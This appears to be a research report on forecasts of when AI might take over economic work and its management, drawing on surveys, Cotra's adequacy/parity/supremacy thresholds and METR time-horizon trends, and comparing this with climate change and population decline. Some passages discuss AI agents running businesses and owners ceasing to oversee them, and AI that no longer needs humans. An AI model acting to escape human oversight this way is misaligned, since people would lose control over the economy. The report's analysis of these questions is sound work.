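# When AI Could Take Over Economic Work and Management, and How That Timing Compares with Genetic Engineering, Climate Change and Population Decline

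## What it would mean for AI to take over economic work and its management

An AI takeover of economic work is a transition in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots come to do most of the tasks that people now do for pay, and to make most of the decisions about which tasks get done. It could happen entirely through ordinary purchases by firms, without force. For most of history, people and working animals (together, "biological agents") have done the world's economic work, and people have managed it. Engines replaced most of the working animals in rich countries, but people still drove the tractors and decided what to plant.

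Researchers disagree by decades about when AI might take over economic work and its management, partly because they mean different things by it. One forecaster means the year when machines could do every job, another means the year when they actually do, and a third may mean the year when people stop being in charge.

### Capability, adoption and control

In a warehouse, pickers take goods off the shelves, a shift planner decides who works when, and a director decides what to stock and whether to buy robots. AI might replace the pickers first, then the planner, then the director. In this report, "capability" means that a machine could do a given job at an acceptable cost. "Adoption" means that machines do most of that job in practice. "Control" means that machines decide what work the warehouse does.

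Robots can now largely do the work of warehouse pickers. The variety of products held them back for years. According to PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026), the Swiss logistics firm MS Direct, which moves more than 32 million items a year, now uses a robot that can pick any product without training and that paid for itself in nine months.

Adoption is patchier. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* that Amazon has well over a million robots, perhaps 1.5 million, and roughly as many employees. At one Amazon site in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots carry goods, sort packages and move trailers. People still work there, but more of their work is now monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to Stenlund (2026) in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*. The adoption delay is the time between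 when a machine can do a job at an acceptable cost and when it does most of that job.

Office work shows the same gap. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in early 2026 that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it. The effects on the economy were still muted.

AI could take over management before it can do all the work being managed. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco firm that stress-tests AI systems, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. According to Ryan in the trade publication RetailWire, Luna chose the concept, set the prices and hired people to work there, whom it monitors through the security cameras. Luna also made mistakes with employee schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed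 by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Larger firms' software also seems to struggle with scheduling people. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes an AI scheduling system at Amazon that reportedly failed and caused trouble with managers.

Luna's control is also partial. Andon Labs chose the goal and supplied the money, and presumably it can close the shop. An AI that makes every daily decision has less control if its owner can overrule it than if its owner has stopped checking, though people working in the shop would see little difference.

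### What the standard terms mean

Most forecasts concern only what AI will be able to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Full automation of labor arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were asked to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." By these definitions, full automation of labor could arrive while warehouses were still fully staffed by people.

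Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labor only by 2116, even though the two milestones sound nearly identical, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a different definition, which required machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. It leaves out two conditions in Grace and colleagues' wording. It sets no limit on cost, so a robot that picked items very well at ten times a picker's wage would count. It also allows people to keep doing up to a tenth of tasks. If those include clearing jams and repairing robots, the warehouse still can't run without people.

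Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. In this report it means AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work, which excludes the physical side of picking. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours they take or the wages they earn, and those give different dates for AGI. The commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

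### What the economic measures would show

Statistical offices do not measure anything these terms describe, but they do publish two measures that come up often in this subject. The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

Suppose that at first 100 people work in the warehouse and each picks 200 parcels a day, or 20,000 in all. Each parcel brings in $1.50 after the firm has paid its suppliers, for a total of $30,000 a day. Each worker earns $200 a day, for a total of $20,000, so the labor share inside the warehouse is 67%.

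After the warehouse brings in robots, sixty people keep picking parcels and forty look after the machines. The robots pick four of every five parcels, and the warehouse now handles 60,000 parcels a day. Competition has pushed revenue down to $1 a parcel, or $60,000 a day in total. Wages have risen to $240 a day per person, or $24,000 a day for all 100 workers.

As output tripled, the share of picking done by people in this warehouse fell from 100% to 20%, and the labor share fell from 67% to 40%. Automation has still been good for the workers, since nobody has lost a job and pay is up by a fifth.

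Total output is a poor guide to a takeover because it rises whether machines help people or replace them. Employment is not much better while demand is growing. The share of tasks done by people comes closest to measuring adoption, but someone has to list the tasks and decide how much weight each gets. The list also changes as new tasks appear, such as robot maintenance. If tasks are weighted by hours of human work, people's share is always 100%, because tasks done entirely by machines get no weight.

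The labor share does fall in this example, which is why economists watch it. But it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents or profit margins, and it can stay high during a takeover. Suppose robots do everything except clear jams, and few people know how to clear them. Jam-clearing is then a bottleneck task, one that machines cannot yet do and that limits total output because other tasks depend on it. The people who can do it might earn wages high enough to keep the labor share up.

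Labor force participation would probably be slow to fall as AI took over work, because people who lose their jobs still count as part of the labor force until they stop looking for another. Participation also falls when a population ages or students stay in school longer, so a drop alone would be weak evidence that AI was replacing workers.

These measures all largely miss changes in control. If the warehouse also employed a director at $1,000 a day and then replaced the director with software, it would lose one job and its labor share would change by less than two percentage points, even though software would now make every important decision.

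### Why the threshold matters

A forecaster who has settled on one meaning of takeover must still choose how complete it has to be. To address this, Cotra asked in a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it vanished. In every major sector, output would fall by 100%, and this has always been true. Farm yields would probably drop by well over 90% without modern machinery, but the machinery would not plant or harvest anything by itself. The losses from removing people and from removing machinery need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive.

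Cotra names three points on the way from there to a sector that doesn't need people. "Adequacy" is when machines alone can first produce anything at all. "Parity" is when removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people. "Supremacy" is when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human who teams up with a chess computer can avoid doing harm only by deferring to it on every move.

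Cotra earlier used a different milestone for AI research, the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra says the 25% figure is fairly arbitrary.

*Y* is output with people and machines together, *H* is output with people alone, and *M* is output with machines alone. In the invented warehouse, *Y* is 60,000 parcels a day. *H* is 20,000 if the hundred workers go back to picking by hand. *M* is zero because the first jam stops the line.

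| Threshold | Condition | Parcels a day without people |
|---|---|---|
| Today | *M* = 0 | 0 |
| Adequacy | *M* > 0 | Any at all |
| Parity | *M* > *H* | More than 20,000 |
| Less than 25% lost | *M* > 0.75*Y* | More than 45,000 |
| Supremacy | *M* > *Y* | More than 60,000 |

A warehouse at parity would still lose up to two thirds of its output if the people left. At the 25% mark, they would still add 15,000 parcels a day. At $1 a parcel, that is worth $150 a day per worker, well below the $240 each earns. The firm would want to cut wages or staff long before people stopped adding to its output, so the date when people lose their jobs may not match any line in the table.

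The number of years between these thresholds is a matter of judgment. For AI research, Cotra's best guess was adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within one more. These short gaps assume that AIs doing research would speed up their own improvement, a feedback loop that warehouse work doesn't have of its own. Even so, Cotra reckons that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time.

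A sector can meet every criterion in the table and still depend on people elsewhere, such as in power stations or chip factories. The strictest threshold covers the whole supply chain and requires AI that could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate this threshold in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks AI may never reach it.

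### Why the order of long-run changes matters

AI is one of several slow changes that could remake the economy. Parents may come to choose their children's genes, the climate is warming, and populations in many countries are shrinking or soon will be. People compare the timing of these changes because the first large one sets the conditions for the rest.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the worry that less intellectually talented people might have more children and so slowly change the species. He answers that natural human evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue moot first. He also argues that societies can rarely stop a profitable technology, but may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive.

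In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) compares the dangers of developing superintelligence before and after advanced nanotechnology. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. It would speed up every other technology and could help manage the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers and then face those of superintelligence as well.

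The difference in speed comes largely from reproduction. A couple can have about one child a year, and that child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. The same paper distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep what it has while its share of total wealth shrinks. Bostrom was writing about future digital minds, but the warehouse workers, with higher pay and a smaller share, are a mild case of the second.

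Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) compares climate change with other influences on economic growth, mainly by the size of their effects rather than their order. It uses the Stern Review's estimate that unchecked warming would be equivalent to permanently losing 5 to 20% of consumption per person. World output per person rose by some 860% over the twentieth century. A 20% loss at the end of such a rise would still leave people nearly eight times as rich as at the start. Bostrom concluded that other influences on growth would "completely swamp" the damage. This assumes that growth continues, which depends partly on the number of workers, human or artificial.

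In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an essay mostly from 2014, Tomasik accepts that other technologies or social forces might come first and deserve higher priority, but argues that AI will dictate the long-term future because it is the "brains of the operation." Tomasik expects a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors change together in response to small advances, because past progress in AI came in small steps, computing power limits what any single insight can do, and firms sell half-finished abilities as soon as they are useful, with people filling in the missing parts. Tomasik therefore expects partial forms of AGI to upend society many times before anyone builds a fully human-level system. The Tracy warehouse fits that picture. If Tomasik is right, AI's takeover of economic work may have no single date to compare with the timing of genetic engineering,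 climate change and population decline, and may instead overlap with them for a long time.

Lukas Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), argues that a superintelligent AI might hold its goals for millions of years. Influence over those goals would then last, whereas most good works "dilute" as societies change or collapse. Gloor considers both a fast and a slow transition plausible, and notes that even a "slow" one of ten or twenty years would leave governments little time to prepare. The argument about lasting influence requires much more than AI taking over economic work, because an economy of competing firms run on artificial workers might change course much as the present one does.

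Warming and falling birth rates have already begun, so by the loosest threshold they came before AI. Comparing their timing makes sense only if every process is held to the same threshold, such as a given change in output or in who does the work. The processes can also affect each other. If a town has fewer young people, employers have fewer pickers to hire and wages rise, so a robot that took nine months to pay for itself takes six.

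## What forecasters predict, and why their dates differ by decades

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do people's work run from 2027 to well into the next century. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions are worded. The clearest example is the survey that produced dates of both 2047 and 2116 from differently worded questions.

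### The survey of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in the fall of 2023. Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Smaller versions ran in 2016 and 2022.

Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for three set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average crossed 50%.

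Even this choice of format moved the date by 17 years. People who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who supplied probabilities put it at 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave 2047.

The dates had also changed sharply from a year earlier, when they were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation of labor. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the larger change in 2023, researchers were presumably reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which both came out in the year before that survey.

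The survey does not seem to have been repeated since 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026. So the most familiar forecasts are three years old.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

The two milestones sound nearly identical, yet respondents put full automation of labor 69 years after HLMI. The gap was more than sixty years in all three waves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes the 2016 wave, gives a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

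Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the 69-year gap, but they list some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Anyone who expects a great war or a collapse might therefore give a later date for full automation, though this would explain the gap only if many respondents expected such an event.

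The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just picked the hardest job they can think of will probably answer with that job in mind, whereas the phrase "every task" brings no particular task to mind. The respondents, themselves AI researchers, often chose work much like their own. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common choice, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Management got 49.

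Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may have answered about adoption, although the question told them not to. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe full automation as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment."

The averaging may stretch the gap further. Respondents who were given fixed years usually considered none later than 2073, 50 years ahead, so their views about later dates had to be extrapolated from fitted curves. An average can also be unstable when a group is split. Suppose that half of the respondents are almost sure of full automation by 2050 and the other half think it impossible before 2150. The average probability then stays close to 50% for a century, and a small change in opinion can move the date when it crosses 50% by decades. An effect like this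 might explain why the predicted date for full automation moved 48 years earlier in a single year.

Respondents do not seem to have known how much their forecasts differed. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and only 10% said "a lot." But respondents who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others did.

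Both dates are for capability, so a delay in adoption does not explain the gap between them. The gap mostly shows how reliable a date from such a survey is.

### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

More recent dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys computer scientists, economists, people who work in AI companies and AI policy, and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

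In this wave, AGI means an AI system on sale to the public that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, assuming it arrives by then, a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

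The condition matters, because 2050 ignores the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying through, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from different questions.)

The institute also asked when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would exist. This makes the question clearer to resolve but adds a delay, since people have to notice AGI and accept that it meets the definition. Dean Ball and Ajeya Cotra already disagree about whether a model on sale in 2025 met OpenAI's definition. LEAP is a three-year project, so anyone who answers "2050" has to imagine what a panel would say long after the real one has disbanded.

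LEAP's version of AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in every respect. It excludes physical work, leaves up to a tenth of the tasks in each job to people, and can cost five times as much as human workers. The panel also answered after two and a half more years of fast progress. Yet its date, 2050, is slightly later than the AI researchers' 2047. Either the panelists are more cautious, or the wait for agreement accounts for a good part of the difference. The similar dates are therefore weak evidence that the two groups agree.

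### Economists on a world with AI chief executives

These dates don't cover what would happen to the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about this. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants were paid for the eight hours it took on average. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this made little difference.

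Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and outdoes every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerk. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarizes it, AI can also run businesses "at the level of a competent CEO."

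An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios described what AI could do but did not specify whether it would be adopted.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. The rapid scenario is not far short of HLMI, which the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027, so economists and AI researchers are fairly close on capability.

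The economists also forecast what each scenario would do to the American economy. These are their medians:

| | Recent level | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in labor productivity | 1.9% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
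| Work hours that use generative AI | 3.4% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

In the rapid scenario, labor force participation falls to 59.1% by 2030. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the decline by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to aging and other trends. Participants from AI companies and policy institutes expected faster growth in that scenario, reaching 5.3% a year by 2050, and a labor share of only 40%. No group's median came close to the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed.

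These medians are very uncertain. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' typical range was 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation.

The forecasts imply a very long adoption delay. In the rapid scenario, machines can do most work as cheaply as people by 2030, yet 55% of adults are still working or looking for work twenty years later. White-collar workers keep their present share of the labor force, about a fifth, although AI can outperform clerks and paralegals. Blue-collar workers fall from 13% to 8%. The 14% forecast for management is the chance that AI could run a company well. Nobody in the study forecast whether shareholders would let it.

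### Do the economists' reasons hold up?

In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason such capable machines would change so little. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to noticeably raise productivity.

Slow adoption explains the growth forecasts for 2030 well, but those for 2050 less well. If it were the main thing limiting growth in 2030, growth should pick up as firms caught up. In the rapid scenario, however, economists expected growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s and only 3.5% in the late 2040s, even as the share of work hours that use AI rose from 24% to 62%. The explanation could still hold if growth surged in the 2030s and then settled, since participants gave no forecasts for the years in between. But the economists' comparison with electricity suggests a slow build-up rather than a surge.

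They also cited trade wars, climate change, an aging population and falling immigration. These could slow growth, but they would do so in every scenario, so they cannot explain why rapid progress in AI adds only about one percentage point to growth. An aging population should, if anything, make artificial workers more useful.

Shortages of chips, electricity and data centers are a better reason to expect slow growth, because AI workers can cost no more than people and still be scarce. This argument weakens over time, since twenty years is long enough to build many power plants. Some economists also expected human labor to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. That could hold growth down for as long as it lasts, so it fits the 2050 figures better than their other reasons.

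Several economists also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. The historical record is a sensible starting point, but the scenario itself is also unprecedented. Karger and colleagues admit that participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question.

Many participants may not have forecast the rapid scenario as written. In their written reasons, the most common departure from it was to assume faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots. An economy with very capable software but limited robots would still need many workers, which would partly explain the modest numbers.

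The forecast effects are substantial. Productivity growth of 4% would be double the present rate, and in the rapid scenario the economy in 2050 is 25% larger than the economists otherwise expect.

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. About 16% came from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely each scenario was. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The researchers concluded that economists disagree much more about what AI will do to the economy than about how good AI will get.

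That result follows partly from the small effects the economists expected. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability below 7%, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap in probability changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. If it added twenty points, the same gap would change expected growth by 2.6 points, and disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. So the finding may not apply to disagreements between economists and people who expect explosive growth.

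### The shortest forecasts

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the Google DeepMind founder, expects AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether an AI that knows only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity. Almost no human worker could pass this test, so an AI might take over most office work and still fail it. An AI that passed might still be unable to do physical work, such as picking a parcel off a shelf.

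Leaders of other frontier laboratories also give dates within about four years, according to Sarma and colleagues. They all have a commercial interest in early dates, which help them raise money and attract staff, but they also see unreleased models before anyone else does.

Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and forecasting websites put AGI in the 2030s. These forecasts have the advantage that users gain from being right rather than from AI arriving. But the reward for a correct forecast about 2035 is years away, and the sites use different criteria for AGI, some of which include robotics. The economist Robin Hanson, who expects shrinking populations to slow innovation, gives a much later date than the laboratories.

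The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates among forecasts with stated probabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though they argue in the same post for such a slowdown. Wanting a pause gives the group some reason to stress how little time is left, but it could also want one because it sincerely believes its dates.

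These dates have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A November update followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. The group used this estimate to infer how much AI was speeding up progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of its model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%.

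Other forecasters changed their dates around the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters who use roughly similar definitions. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, and several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. They were probably responding to the same few model releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

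| Forecast | Made in | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labor | 2023 | Every occupation, more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | 2023 | Every task, more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical tasks in each office job, at up to five times the cost, with the panel's agreement | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
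| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | As for LEAP experts | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | A broad range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain some of these differences but not the largest one, the gap of about twenty years between the LEAP experts' dates and the AI Futures Project's. Both groups are forecasting AI that can do office work at a professional level or better.

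### How well earlier forecasts have done

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do." That is very nearly the modern definition of HLMI, and no such machine existed by 1985. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an amateur website, lists similar predictions. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

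A collection made up of failures shows that leading experts have been badly wrong about exactly this question, predicting too early a date each time, but it can't show how often forecasters fail. Of the more recent public predictions, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete was among the misses. But the site picks the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

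On tests of what AI models can do, experts have lately erred the other way, expecting slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a late 2025 round of the LEAP survey that asked about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them, and solving two or three more could raise a model's score a lot.

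The same thing happened in the spring, when LEAP panelists forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

People who expected AI soon did better on such tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

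The boldest forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded their own scenario in February and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from a wider range of people with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd may not be neutral, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but Todd's own forecasts were also too slow.

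This record suggests that forecasters with early dates are the better guide to AI capability over the next year or two, with some allowance for delay. AI researchers in 2023 often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last that machines would master, but coding is now among the work that AI does best, which counts against their forecasts.

It is much weaker evidence about when machines will do most work in practice. Simon's generation also had real successes, in chess and logic, but wrongly assumed that machines would master the rest of human work at the same speed. Nobody yet has a track record of forecasting how fast very capable AI changes an economy. The earliest forecasts of growth and labor force participation in the study by Karger and colleagues are for 2030.

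## How fast the range of tasks AI can complete is growing

Forecasters who expect AI to take over economic work soon rely heavily on the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. METR estimates this length, measured by the time a human expert needs for the same task, and calls it the AI's time horizon. It was about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and about a working week for the best models in November 2026.

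### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest is picking out a particular type of file from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Changing a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs many times faster takes about eight hours.

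The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. They defined a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it. They estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no timings. Each AI tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling curve to each AI's results:

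*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The researchers estimate *h* and *b* separately for each AI. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. If *b* is 2/3, for example, the 80% horizon is an eighth of the 50% horizon, so an AI that completes half of eight-hour tasks would complete 80% of one-hour tasks.

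A 40-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour math problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

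### The newest readings

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, which gave a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days.

Recent growth has been much faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how the horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older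 models changed less. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week is presumably a 50% horizon. As a rough check, the horizon grew from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours in about 19 months, which is 4.5 doublings at about 4.3 months each. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, since few experts will spend weeks on a task just to be timed.

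Horizons are much shorter at 80% success. During the LEAP survey in spring 2026, the record 80% horizon rose from 1.5 hours to 3.1 hours, set by a preview of Claude Mythos. Press reports of the November update give no 80% figure, but it can be roughly estimated from older results. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it must have been at least eight times shorter, because that model reached 12 hours at 50% at a time when no model had passed 1.5 hours at 80%. Dividing the best autumn models' 50% horizon of a 40-hour week by five to eight gives an 80% horizon of five to eight hours.

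Each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. All the growth since o3 has been above 30 minutes, so the small difference in difficulty between shorter tasks can't explain it.

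### From a working week to a working month

If the trend continues, the time until AI reaches a given horizon is:

time = doubling time × log2(target / current)

To reach a working month, or about 167 hours, the horizon has to grow 54-fold from the 3.1 hours that the Mythos preview reached in May 2026. That is 5.75 doublings. They would take 23 months at four months each, ending in April 2028, or 40 months at seven months each, ending in September 2029.

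The November readings give these dates:

| Success rate | Horizon in November 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
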